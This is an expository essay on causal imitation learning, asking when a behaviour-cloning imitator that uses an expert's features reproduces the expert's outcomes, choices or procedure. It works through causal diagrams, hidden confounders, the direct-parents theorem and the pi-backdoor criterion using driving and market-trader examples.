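# Does an imitator that uses an expert's features reproduce the expert's strategy?

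## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

People, animals and machines all learn skills by imitation, which means watching what an expert does in different situations and trying to do the same. Imitation seems dependable if we assume that a learner who bases decisions on the same features of the situation as the expert will come to act as the expert does. A feature is any variable on which a decision can depend, such as the distance to the next car or the colour of a traffic light.

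A learner driver sits beside her instructor for some weeks and watches what he watches, mostly the mirrors, the car in front and the pavement near schools. She notices that he brakes when the gap closes and slows down when children stand at the kerb. Even if she watches the same things when she drives, she might not drive as he does. He may hear a horn that she ignores, or feel through the pedals that the road is wet. She may have seen him drive only in good weather. She could also end up driving just as he does but for different reasons, and then it is unclear whether she has learned his strategy or only its results.

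Engineers who train machines from demonstrations face the same question in a form precise enough for proofs and experiments. Researchers in causal imitation learning, a small field that applies the mathematics of cause and effect to this kind of training, have proved one version of the claim and worked out what happens when the conditions of the proof fail. Following their work requires some vocabulary from machine learning and causal modelling, and care with two phrases in the claim, "the same features" and "as the expert does", because each has several meanings.

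### Learning from recorded decisions

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The imitator is the learner that trains on recorded decisions, and the expert is the person or system that made them. An expert need not be human or especially good. The paper describes work in which the expert is a scheduling algorithm, and other work that starts from demonstrations full of noise and poor choices.

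A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each value of the features. Researchers write π(x | z) for the probability of action x when the features take the value z. A policy for amber lights might be to brake with probability 0.8 if the stop line is more than 30 metres away and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to learn a policy from demonstrations. The imitator learns to predict the expert's action from the features, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from pixels. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace the method back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. Its basic procedure has changed little. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe an engineer who collects demonstrations, chooses a type of model (a neural network,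 say) and a loss function that scores the disagreement between predicted and demonstrated actions, then adjusts the model to minimise the total loss.

For policies that output probabilities, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in robots and other physical systems, gives the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the expert's actual choice. The loss is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.303 if it was 0.1. With unlimited demonstrations and a flexible enough model, the policy with the lowest average loss is π(x | z) = P(x | z), the frequency with which the expert chose x when the features were z. In practice the imitator has to estimate that frequency from single choices. If an instructor turns right at a crossroads 80% of the time, each record shows only which way the instructor turned on that occasion. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis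 contrast this with knowledge distillation, in which a student network receives the teacher network's whole set of probabilities.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the expert was trying to achieve, while behaviour cloning only copies what the expert did. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives rewards for what it does. The inverse method starts from the expert's behaviour, infers a reward function that would explain it, and then trains a policy to earn that reward. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two approaches using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly, given some example routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no guidance at intersections the expert never visited. An imitator that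 infers the reward may learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful anywhere in the city.

The inverse method reaches further, but many different reward functions can lead to the same best policy, so demonstrations alone cannot identify the right one. The engineer has to add some principle for choosing among them. The question about features also applies to the inverse method. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that both families of methods rely on the expert's inputs being available to the imitator.

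### A causal diagram of one driver

Whether an imitator succeeds depends on what causes what, and a causal diagram is the standard way to write that down. It is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow marks a direct effect. Zhang and colleagues use a case from highway driving, in which drones film traffic from above and an engineer wants to learn from the footage how drivers control their speed. A simplified version has four variables:

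- D, the distance to the car in front
- L, whether that car's tail light is on
- X, whether the driver brakes (the action)
- Y, whether things go well (the outcome)

Someone would judge the driving by its outcome, Y, which the records usually do not contain. The driver looks at the distance, D, and the light, L, when deciding how to brake, X (D → X, L → X). The outcome depends on all three (D → Y, L → Y, X → Y).

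The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it, so the parents of X are D and L. These are the features the driver uses, in the sense that changing one of them can change what she does. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. If the diagram also included the driver's awareness of the light, L would affect X only through that awareness and would no longer be a parent of X. The diagram has no arrow between D and L, so it represents a world in which neither the distance nor the tail light affects the other.

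Now suppose the drone cannot record tail lights. L is then a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects two or more of the variables under study. A diagram that omits L conventionally shows its influence as a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects, here X ↔ Y. Leaving out that arrow assumes that braking and outcome share no unrecorded cause.

**Intervention.** Diagrams of this kind earn their keep when someone changes part of the system. Each variable has its own mechanism, and the probability of any combination of values is the product of the mechanisms:

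P(d, l, x, y) = P(d) · P(l) · P(x | d, l) · P(y | d, l, x)

When an imitator takes over the brake, one factor changes. The driver's mechanism P(x | d, l) goes out and the imitator's policy comes in, while distances, tail lights and the consequences of braking carry on as before. An imitator that sees only the distance therefore produces outcomes with probability

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(d) · P(l) · π(x | d) · P(y | d, l, x)

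where the sum runs over all values of d, l and x. The symbol do(π), called the do-operator, marks an intervention that sets the action by the policy π whatever would otherwise have determined it. On the graph, an intervention erases the arrows into X and draws new ones from the features that the policy reads.

Observing a value and setting it can lead to very different conclusions. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine with a barometer that measures the pressure in the boiler. The reading is a good guide to the pressure, but if someone breaks the barometer and forces the needle to zero, the pressure doesn't change.

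The driving diagram shows that an imitator can match the records exactly and still do much worse than the expert. In a simple version, every variable is 0 or 1, and D and L are independent fair coins. The driver brakes exactly when D and L are equal, and the outcome is good exactly when the action follows that rule. This is unrealistic, but Zhang and colleagues choose functions of this type because they make the arithmetic easy. The expert always gets a good outcome. The drone records D and X but not L, and in its records the driver brakes half the time at either distance. An imitator that reproduces P(x | d) exactly therefore brakes with probability 0.5 whatever the values of D and L, and it gets a good outcome only half the time.

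**Blocked paths.** Proofs about imitation need a way to tell from a diagram which variables can carry information about which others. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, regardless of the arrows' directions. Information can pass along the path X ← L → Y because the tail light L affects both the action X and the outcome Y, so certain actions and outcomes tend to occur together. Looking only at moments when the light is on removes this source of association. Statisticians call this restriction conditioning on L and say that L blocks the path.

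Conditioning has the opposite effect where two arrows meet head to head, as in D → X ← L. The middle variable is called a collider, and conditioning on it, or on any of its effects, opens a path that was closed. For example, distance and tail light are generally unrelated, but a more ordinary driver brakes if the gap is short or if the light ahead is on. If we look only at the moments when she brakes, the light must have been on whenever the gap was long.

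The full rule, which Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, state in an equivalent form, runs as follows. A set of variables Z blocks a path if

- the path passes through a member of Z that is not a collider on that path, or
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it belongs to Z.

When Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent once the values in Z are known. Proofs about imitation usually apply this rule after removing the arrows that leave X, so that any path still joining X to Y reflects shared causes and not the effect of braking. The driving diagram has two such paths, X ← D → Y and X ← L → Y. Conditioning on distance blocks only the path through D. Blocking the path through L requires conditioning on the tail light, which the drone never recorded.

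### What "the same features" can mean

Someone who claims that an imitator has the same features as the expert may mean either that both can observe the same things or that the same things affect what both do. An example from de Haan and colleagues shows the difference. Two networks learn to drive by behaviour cloning. Network A receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver brakes. Network B receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the demonstrations well, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the indicator is on.

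The human driver could see both the road and the dashboard, and braked for pedestrians. Network A had the same features available as the driver but used different ones, while B used the same features as the driver despite having fewer available. In a diagram, this difference shows up in which arrows point to the action. The driver's braking causes the indicator to light, so the arrow runs from braking to the indicator, and switching the indicator on by hand would not make the driver brake. For network A, the arrow runs from the indicator to braking. De Haan and colleagues use the term "nuisance variables" for variables that correlate with the expert's action without affecting it, and an imitator's reliance on them is called "causal confusion".

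The phrase can also mean that the imitator's features carry the same information as the expert's, even if the features themselves differ. Kumor and colleagues describe a human driver who reacts to car horns and a self-driving car that has cameras but no microphone. In their toy model, three variables, each 0 or 1, describe the cars in front, behind and to the side. The horn sounds when an odd number of these variables equal 1, and the driver's action depends only on the horn. The self-driving car can see all three variables, so it can work out whether the number is odd and do exactly what the driver does, although the two use no features in common. Without the side camera, the car sees only two of the variables, which leave odd and even equally likely, so it can do no better than chance.

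In everyday talk, "looking at the same things" can have any of these meanings. An engineer who reports that a robot and its human teacher had the same camera view has shown that the same information was available to both, but not that they used the same parts of it. A robot with entirely different sensors may still have all the information it needs.

### What "acting as the expert does" can mean

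It is also unclear what counts as reproducing the expert's strategy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that some tasks require the imitator to reproduce the expert's precise trajectory, while others allow it to reach a similar end result by a different path. For strategy, the difference between what the expert chooses and how the expert arrives at that choice also matters.

**Outcomes.** An imitator matches the expert's outcomes if P(y | do(π)) = P(y), meaning that each outcome is as likely under the imitator's policy as under the expert's. This can happen even when the two often choose differently. Suppose a taxi driver takes the river road on dry days and the hill road on wet days. The river road takes 20 minutes and the hill road 30, whatever the weather, and 70% of days are dry. An imitator that knows nothing about the weather chooses at random, taking the river road 70% of the time.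 Its journeys have the same distribution of lengths as the driver's, 20 minutes on 70% of days and 30 minutes on the rest, but the two choose the same road on only 58% of days (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Zhang and colleagues prove that drawing actions at the expert's overall frequencies is enough to reproduce the distribution of outcomes for a diagram in which the action influences the outcome and nothing else connects them.

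**Choices.** A stricter standard is that the imitator chooses as the expert would in each situation, with the same probabilities if the expert's choices vary. An imitator can meet this standard in every recorded situation and still fail it elsewhere. Suppose an instructor brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below two seconds, and every recorded drive takes place at 54 kilometres per hour, or 15 metres per second. A two-second gap is then always 30 metres, so an imitator that learns to brake below 30 metres agrees with the instructor in all the recorded situations. At 108 kilometres per hour, the instructor brakes at 60 metres and the imitator waits until 30. Tests on drives like the recorded ones would not reveal this difference. Matching the expert's choices therefore has a weak form, limited to situations like those in the demonstrations, and a strong form that includes situations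 nobody demonstrated.

**Procedure.** The most demanding standard requires the imitator to produce its choices by the same internal computation as the expert. Suppose one driver finds her way around town by searching a map for the shortest route. Another uses a table that lists the next turn for every pair of starting point and destination, which takes 39,800 entries for a town with 200 junctions. They make the same turns, but a chess coach or a cognitive psychologist would probably say they use different strategies, because one plans and the other looks up the answer. If a street closed, the first driver could search for a new route, while the table would still list turns into the closed street. A third driver who searches backwards from the destination would make the same turns as the first even after the closure, despite using a different procedure, provided there is always a single shortest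 route.

Engineers often want the imitator's procedure to differ from the expert's. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say one advantage of imitation learning is that a compact network, once trained, can replace an expert algorithm that is slow and uses a lot of memory. This is an advantage only because the network does not go through the algorithm's steps.

These standards can be ranked, with procedure implying choices and choices implying outcomes, only if a "situation" includes everything that matters. The clone that could not see tail lights braked exactly as often as the expert at every distance, yet had half the expert's success. Its choice probabilities matched the expert's perfectly if a situation is defined by distance alone, but poorly if the definition also includes the tail light. Whether an imitator makes the same choices as the expert therefore depends on which features define a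 situation.

### The argument in six premises

With these distinctions in place, the claim can take the form of an argument.

1. The imitator observes everything that determines the expert's action.
2. No hidden confounder affects that action.
3. The imitator uses those features as the expert does.
4. The imitator estimates the expert's choice probabilities correctly wherever it will act.
5. Actions and the environment work in the same way for both.
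6. Matching the expert's outcomes or choices is what "reproducing the strategy" means.

Therefore, an imitator that uses the expert's features reproduces the expert's strategy.

In a diagram, Premise 1 requires every parent of the expert's action to be among the features the imitator can observe. Kumor and colleagues call this a "somewhat stringent condition", since the expert's and imitator's senses have to be "perfectly matched", and human drivers hear things that cameras do not pick up. "Everything" here excludes pure chance. If a driver's foot sometimes slips for reasons unrelated to anything else, the imitator does not need to observe the cause. The slips only make her choices a little random, and a policy that chooses actions with set probabilities can reproduce that.

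Premise 2 concerns influences that the diagram does not name. Someone can give the imitator every feature the expert is aware of using and still miss a mood or a hunch that affects both the expert's action and the outcome. On the diagram, the premise means that no two-headed arrow touches X. Premises 1 and 2 together are the conditions of Zhang and colleagues' theorem that shared inputs make imitation possible.

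Premise 3 concerns how the imitator uses what it can observe. Demonstrations usually contain much information that is irrelevant to the task, and Gammelli and colleagues consider identifying the relevant information one of the field's central challenges. De Haan and colleagues observe that if each recorded variable either affects the expert's action or does not, n variables allow 2ⁿ different sets of causes. Twenty variables give more than a million possible sets. The premise also covers how the features enter the decision. Two drivers may both use speed and distance, but one may divide distance by speed while the other adds up penalty points.

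The important words in premise 4 are "wherever it will act". An imitator with few demonstrations may get the probabilities wrong even in familiar situations, but more data will fix that. Getting them right is harder in situations that the demonstrations do not contain, and the imitator's own actions can lead it into such situations. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot hand that grasps an object slightly off-centre and so receives a view that no demonstration included. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between the situations in training and those in use covariate shift; distribution shift is the more general term.

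The formula for P(y | do(π)) already relied on premise 5, because it kept every factor except the policy as it was under the expert. That is reasonable if the imitator takes over the expert's car on the same roads. Gammelli and colleagues point to a common case where it is not: a human demonstrates and a robot imitates. The robot may be physically unable to perform some of the demonstrated actions, and even if it can, the best policy for a human body may not be the best one for the robot's.

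Unlike the other five, the sixth premise can't be established by proof or experiment, because it is about what people mean, or ought to mean, by a strategy. A company that wants parcels delivered on time will probably accept it. A psychologist who wants to know how a doctor reaches a diagnosis will probably reject it, and premises 1 to 5 could all be true of an imitator without her learning what she wanted to know.

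The six premises are meant to be jointly sufficient, but each one need not be necessary. The car without a microphone violates premise 1, since it cannot observe the horn that determines the driver's action, yet it still acts as the driver does. So if a premise is false in some case, we still have to check whether the imitator fails or whether something else makes up for the missing premise.

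## The theorem that shared inputs make imitation succeed

The first two premises are that the imitator observes everything that determines the expert's action and that no hidden confounder affects that action. They are also the conditions of a theorem that Zhang and colleagues first circulated in a technical report in June 2020. The theorem is about outcomes, which the imitator usually doesn't see, so they had to start by defining what it means to reproduce outcomes that aren't in the data.

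### What makes an outcome imitable

An engineer with drone footage can count how often each combination of recorded values occurs, and she may know enough about driving to draw a causal diagram. She does not know the mechanisms behind the arrows, such as how sharply the risk of a collision rises as the gap closes. Many sets of mechanisms fit the same diagram, and each complete set is a model. Zhang and colleagues call an outcome imitable if there is a policy that

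- uses only features the imitator can observe when it acts,
- follows from the diagram and the recorded data alone, and
- makes P(y | do(π)) equal to P(y) in every model that fits the diagram.

The features can't include consequences of the action, so a braking policy can't take as input the brake lights that its braking will turn on.

The words "in every model" make the definition strict. Suppose two models produce identical records, but no single policy reproduces the expert's outcomes in both. Any method that uses only the records must give the same policy for both models, so it fails in at least one, and the engineer cannot tell which model describes her world. The outcome is therefore not imitable, even if a clone happens to do well in the actual world.

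The definition also requires equality, so an imitator that did better than the expert would fail it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) only requires an imitating policy to do at least as well as the expert on average.

### The theorem and its proof

Zhang and colleagues call their result "Imitation by Direct Parents". Suppose that every parent of the action X is among the imitator's available features, and that no two-headed arrow points to X. Then the outcome is imitable, and the policy that imitates it is

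π(x | available features) = P(x | parents of X)

This is behaviour cloning from the expert's own features, and the authors present the theorem as a causal justification for it.

The driving example shows why it works. Let Z stand for what the drone records about the speeds and positions of the two cars, and L for the tail light of the car in front. In the paper's version Z can affect L. As before, the joint probability is a product of mechanisms:

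P(z, l, x, y) = P(z) · P(l | z) · P(x | z, l) · P(y | z, l, x)

With an imitator that observes both Z and L at the wheel, it becomes

P(z, l, x, y | do(π)) = P(z) · P(l | z) · π(x | z, l) · P(y | z, l, x)

The two lines differ in one factor, and they are identical if the imitator sets π(x | z, l) equal to P(x | z, l).

The general proof has to allow for hidden confounders elsewhere in the diagram. Fog, for instance, might affect both the distance between the cars and the risk of a collision. Each variable then depends on its parents and on some unrecorded noise, and a two-headed arrow means that two variables share noise. If no such arrow points to X, the noise behind the action is independent of the noise behind everything else. Averaging over it leaves the plain frequency P(x | parents of X), and all the other mechanisms, with their shared noise, go into a single remaining factor Q:

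P(all variables) = P(x | parents of X) · Q

P(all variables | do(π)) = π(x | parents of X) · Q

As before, copying the expert's frequencies makes the two lines identical. Zhang and colleagues instead use Judea Pearl's rules for converting statements about interventions into statements about observations, and they derive equality only for the outcome. The argument from factors gives a stronger result, because the whole joint distribution is unchanged. If a fleet manager later judges the driving by fuel use or passenger comfort, the imitator will match the expert on those measures too, and on any combination of them.

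The theorem's policy ignores any available feature that is not a parent of the action. With exact probabilities, including other features that precede the action would do no harm, because they don't help to predict the action once the parents' values are known. P(x | parents and other features) then equals P(x | parents). An engineer with unlimited data would therefore not need to know which features the expert used. She would only need to know that the records contained all of them and that none of the features she gave the imitator was a consequence of the action. The choice of features matters a great deal when data are limited.

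### The tail light that the drone missed

In the paper's own numerical version of the highway example, every variable is 0 or 1, and X = 1 means that the driver accelerates. The operation "xor" gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Z and an unnamed background variable U are independent fair coins, and the rest follows from them:

- L = Z xor U
- X = Z xor not-L
- Y = X xor Z xor L

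The four equally likely cases come out like this:

| Z | U | L | X (expert) | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The expert accelerates exactly when Z and L are equal, and she always gets the good outcome, so she scores 1.

An imitator that clones her from Z alone accelerates half the time at either value of Z and scores 0.5, like the earlier clone that used only the distance. Any other policy that uses only Z also scores 0.5, because at each value of Z, accelerating is right in one case and wrong in the other.

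If the drone does record the tail light, the theorem applies. Z and L are the only parents of X, and U is no longer a hidden confounder because it affects X only through L. P(X = 1 | z, l) is 1 when z and l are equal and 0 when they differ. An imitator that copies these frequencies reproduces every row of the table and scores 1.

Substituting the tail light's equation, L = Z xor U, into the expert's rule gives X = not-U, and the outcome becomes Y = X xor U. The expert is therefore responding to U, which she can work out from Z and L together but not from either alone. Bareinboim and colleagues present the example in this reduced form, with U as the deceleration of the car in front. The driver accelerates when the car ahead is not slowing down and does not accelerate when it is.

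They also use it to show that inverse reinforcement learning can fail for the same reason as cloning. Suppose an engineer can measure Y in the records but not U. Every recorded outcome is good, whether the expert accelerated or held back, because the expert always chose correctly. If the engineer treats these success rates as the effects of the two actions, she will conclude that any policy scores 1, including one that always accelerates, which actually scores 0.5.

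### A cause that no feature reveals

The imitator in the tail-light example lacked a feature that the diagram named. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the diagram names no features at all, and a hidden cause does the damage. U is a fair coin again, and

- X = U
- W = X
- Y = U xor not-W

The action X affects the outcome Y through W, and U affects both X and Y, so the diagram is X → W → Y with a two-headed arrow between X and Y.

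A market trader's business would fit these functions. Every evening she orders umbrellas or sunhats for the next day (X), following a hunch about the weather that she can't explain but is always right. The stock on her stall (W) is whatever she ordered. She sells out (Y = 1) if the stock suits the weather (U), so she sells out every day.

An imitator studies her order book and sees umbrellas half the time and sunhats half the time, with no pattern. Whatever policy it adopts, its orders are independent of the weather. If it orders umbrellas with probability p, it sells out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. The proof fails here because it averages over the noise that affects the action separately from the rest, which is invalid when the same noise, U, also affects the outcome.

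This example shows that premises 1 and 2 are distinct. X has no parents in the diagram, so the imitator trivially observes all of them, yet it still fails. Equal sensors are therefore not enough, although Zhang and colleagues' summary of their theorem, that imitation is always possible if expert and learner "share the same policy space", might suggest they are. The trader and her imitator read the same weather reports and look at the same sky, but her hunch has another source.

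Researchers often treat the two premises as one. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) describe the usual assumption as one of equal sensory capabilities and call it "no unobserved confounders". They note that a feature hidden from the imitator becomes a hidden confounder for it, as the tail light did when the drone failed to record it. The two failures look the same to the imitator, but an engineer can fix only one of them by adding a sensor, such as a better camera to record tail lights. Nobody knows what to measure to record the trader's hunch.

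### Matching an outcome and predicting one

An engineer may be able to show that a policy will match the expert without being able to work out what the policy would achieve. Statisticians call a policy's effect identifiable if the diagram and the recorded data determine it uniquely. Zhang and colleagues define this for a set of policies, so the diagram and data must uniquely determine the effect of every policy in the set.

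When the records leave out the outcome, its distribution under a policy is never identifiable, because two models can produce identical records but have different mechanisms for the outcome. A bad outcome could occur 10% of the time in one model and 90% of the time in the other. The direct-parents theorem holds in both, so in each model the imitator's bad outcomes are as frequent as the expert's, even though we can't determine that frequency from the records.

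The reverse can also happen. Suppose the trader's records do include her sales, and that her supplier sends the wrong stock one day in ten, at random. She now sells out on 90% of days. An analyst can calculate what any ordering policy would achieve with the front-door formula, a method from causal inference that works here because orders affect sales only through the stock that arrives:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(w | x) · [ Σ P(y | w, x′) · P(x′) ]

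The outer sum runs over the stock w and the inner one over the trader's own past orders x′. Consider the days when umbrellas arrived. If she had ordered umbrellas, it rained and she sold out. If she had ordered sunhats, the supplier had made a mistake, the sun shone and she did not sell out. She places each order half the time, so the inner sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The days when sunhats arrived give the same figure, so the analyst predicts a 50% chance of selling out whatever the order. (The supplier's mistakes are essential to this calculation. Without them, the records would contain no days when the stock differed from the order, and the analyst could not fill in half of the formula.)

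The analyst can therefore predict the result of every policy, but none reaches 90%. The effect is identifiable even though the outcome is not imitable, and Zhang and colleagues call these two properties orthogonal.

Imitation can be possible without identification because it requires much less. The imitator only has to reproduce the effect of the expert's policy, which already occurred where the data were recorded, whereas identification also covers policies that nobody has tried. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a diagram with two successive decisions in which cloning the expert from a certain set of features reproduces the expert's outcomes. The data would not determine the effects of other policies that use those features, even if the outcome were recorded.

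### A van with weaker brakes

The factor Q appears in both lines of the proof because the expert and the imitator act in the same world and their actions have the same effects. The theorem assumes this as premise 5.

Suppose the expert drives at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary queue and brakes hard when it is 30 metres away. Her car slows by 8 metres per second every second, so it stops in 25 metres, 5 metres short of the queue. The imitator has the same view of the road and brakes at the same point, but it drives a van that slows by only 5 metres per second every second. The van needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the queue at 10 metres per second. To stop 5 metres short, as the expert did, the imitator would have to brake 45 metres away, so in the van it cannot match both her choice of braking point and her outcome.

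The surroundings can change as well as the vehicle. Tagor and colleagues mention that wind, friction and payload may shift without warning between the demonstrations and later use. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) treats how a cloned policy behaves in a changed environment and how the expert's action depends on the situation as separate questions.

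We can tell from the factors which changes are harmless. If traffic gets denser, P(z) changes, but the expert would presumably still respond to each combination of distance and tail light as before. Q then becomes Q′ for both her and the imitator. The imitator no longer produces the outcomes in the records, but it produces the ones she would have produced in the denser traffic. This works only if the records contain the combinations of features that occur in dense traffic, because the imitator has no frequencies to copy for combinations that were never recorded.

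The van is a harder case because the expert herself would probably not keep her old policy in it. After a few uncomfortable stops, she would brake earlier. The strength of the brakes was a feature she had used all along, but it never varied because she gave every demonstration in the same car, and neither the data nor the diagram showed that she used it. Some failures of premise 5 are therefore failures of premise 1 that the demonstrations could not have revealed.

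### Copying a flawed expert

The theorem applies to any expert, good or bad. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a driver who should choose X = 1 every time but does so only 90% of the time because of random operating errors. The outcome Y equals the action X, and its score is αY for some unknown number α, so the driver averages 0.9α. Her clone also chooses X = 1 with probability 0.9 and averages the same score, as the theorem guarantees.

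An imitator that uses inverse reinforcement learning can do better if it is also given the information that α is positive. X = 1 is then always the better choice, whatever the size of α, and always choosing it scores α. The improvement depends entirely on this outside information, because if α were negative, the same policy would be the worst one available.

It isn't obvious which of the two has reproduced the expert's strategy. The clone has her policy, mistakes included, but it makes its mistakes at different moments, so it agrees with her on only 82% of occasions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The other imitator leaves out her slips, so it has a different policy but agrees with her on 90%. Someone who thinks of a strategy as what the expert was trying to do will probably prefer this imitator, while someone who wants to predict how often accidents happen will prefer the clone.

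The theorem fixes only the probability of each action for each value of the features, so any procedure that yields those probabilities will do. Bareinboim and colleagues mention two rules for choosing X = 1 with probability 0.9. Both draw a random number between 0 and 1. One sets X = 1 if the number is at most 0.9, and the other if it is at least 0.1. Given the same draw, the rules disagree one time in five, but no amount of data on how often each action is chosen could distinguish them.

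The theorem also assumes that the imitator knows the expert's choice probabilities exactly. A real imitator estimates them from a limited number of demonstrations. Tagor and colleagues found that clones with suitable features still drifted off course in long simulated mazes as small errors built up.

### Imitation without the theorem's conditions

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for imitation but not necessary. Zhang and colleagues show this by deleting the arrow from the tail light to the outcome in the highway diagram. The expert still looks at the light and the drone still fails to record it, so premise 1 is false. But an imitator that clones the expert using Z alone now reproduces the outcome.

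This diagram would be right if the outcome were fuel use, which depends on the driver's acceleration and the cars' speeds and positions but not directly on anyone's tail light. In the numerical example, the expert produces four combinations of Z, L and X, each a quarter of the time. The clone that cannot see L produces all eight possible combinations, each an eighth of the time, so it does not reproduce the joint distribution. But the expert and the clone both produce each of the four pairs of Z and X a quarter of the time, so any outcome that depends only on Z and X has the same distribution for both.

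The same clone, following the same policy, is therefore a perfect imitator if we judge it by fuel and no better than a coin flip if we judge it by whether it responds correctly to the car ahead. The choice of outcome makes no difference when the direct-parents theorem applies, but if the imitator lacks one of the expert's features, its success depends on whether that feature has a path to the outcome that doesn't go through the expert's action.

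Hidden confounders can be harmless for a similar reason. A driver who oversleeps may accelerate harder and leave her bed unmade. Oversleeping is a hidden cause of both, so a two-headed arrow joins her acceleration to the state of her bed, which violates premise 2. An imitator that doesn't know when she got up can still match her safety record if oversleeping affects safety only through how hard she accelerates. Zhang and colleagues' π-backdoor criterion, a general test for whether a set of available features is enough, checks for other routes between the action and the outcome.

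## When other features can replace the expert's

The self-driving car without a microphone could act exactly as its human driver did, although the two used no features in common. In the model that Kumor and colleagues use for this case, F, B and S describe the cars in front, behind and to the side. Each is a fair coin, and the rest follows from them:

- H = F xor B xor S (the horn)
- X = H (the driver's action)
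- Y = not-X xor F xor B xor S (the outcome)

The outcome is good exactly when the action equals F xor B xor S. The driver therefore always scores 1, and so does an imitator that sees all three cars. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5.

The drop is so large because S is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If S were 1 only one time in ten, an imitator that always chose F xor B would score 0.9, and a clone that reproduced P(x | f, b) would score 0.82. Both would still score lower than the driver, and an engineer who sees only the diagram can't tell how much lower.

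### The π-backdoor criterion

Zhang and colleagues give a general test, the π-backdoor criterion, for whether a set of features can replace the expert's. It uses the causal diagram with the arrows that leave the action X removed. A set of available features satisfies the criterion, and is called admissible, if it blocks every remaining path between X and the outcome Y.

In the horn example, the remaining paths are X ← H ← F → Y and the matching paths through B and S. The set {F, B, S} blocks all three. So does {H}, the driver's own feature, since every path out of X goes through the horn. The set {F, B} leaves X ← H ← S → Y open.

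Their second theorem states that the outcome is imitable if and only if an admissible set exists, and that cloning the expert on that set, π(x | z) = P(x | z), reproduces the outcome. The method is still behaviour cloning, and the theorem only specifies which features to use. The direct-parents theorem is a special case, because under its conditions the parents of the action always form an admissible set.

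The engineer needs to check only one set of features, no matter how many are available. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) show in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that if any set is admissible, so is the set of all available features that affect the action or the outcome, directly or through other variables. They add that a smaller admissible set is better in practice because the imitator can learn from it with less data.

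To see why an admissible set is enough, consider only the moments when its features have some particular values z. All the paths that run through shared causes are blocked, so any remaining association between action and outcome is the effect of the action itself. The outcomes that followed when the expert chose x are then a fair guide to what will follow when the imitator chooses x. In symbols,

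P(y) = Σ P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z)

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) · π(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z)

where the sums run over x and z. The two lines are equal if the imitator copies P(x | z).

This guarantee is weaker than the one for an imitator that has all the expert's features, because that imitator preserves the joint distribution of every variable. Suppose the horn sometimes sounds for no reason and the driver reacts to it anyway. An imitator that sees all three cars will make unnecessary moves as often as she does, but at different moments. Its outcomes match hers, although its actions don't follow the horn.

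Zhang and colleagues also tried substitution on 100 randomly generated models with two-valued variables. On average across the models, the imitator's average outcome differed from the expert's by 0.0016 when it had the expert's own inputs and by 0.0059 when it had to rely on information that the expert did not use. The imitators were neural networks that learned from samples, so some error was inevitable. More recently, in simulations by Bareinboim and colleagues, clones that used admissible features again performed like the expert.

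### A feature that makes the imitator worse

Extra features that precede the action are harmless when the records contain all the expert's features, but they can be harmful when one is missing.

Zhang and colleagues add a car in the left lane to their highway example, and the drone records whether it brakes (W). The tail light L, which the drone misses, affects both the driver's action and the left-hand car's braking. The weather U, also unrecorded, affects that car's braking and the outcome. This gives the path

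X ← L → W ← U → Y

W is a collider on this path, so an imitator that uses W opens it.

A small model of theirs shows the damage in numbers. L and U are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.618. The left-hand car brakes (W = 1) only if both are 1, the expert sets X = L, and the outcome is good if X and U differ. One clone ignores W and chooses X = 1 with probability 0.618. The other copies P(x | w), so it always chooses X = 1 when W = 1 and does so with probability 0.382 when W = 0. These are their chances of a good outcome:

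| | When W = 1 (38.2% of the time) | When W = 0 (61.8%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0.764 | 0.472 |
| Clone that ignores W | 0.382 | 0.528 | 0.472 |
| Clone that uses W | 0 | 0.472 | 0.292 |

When W = 0, L and U can't both be 1, so whenever the expert chooses X = 1, U must be 0 and the outcome is good. The clone that uses W chooses X = 1 equally often at W = 0, but without access to L, it often does so when U is 1. It therefore succeeds much less often than the expert at W = 0, while failing as often as she does at W = 1. The clone that ignores W does worse than the expert at one value of W and better at the other, and these differences cancel exactly.

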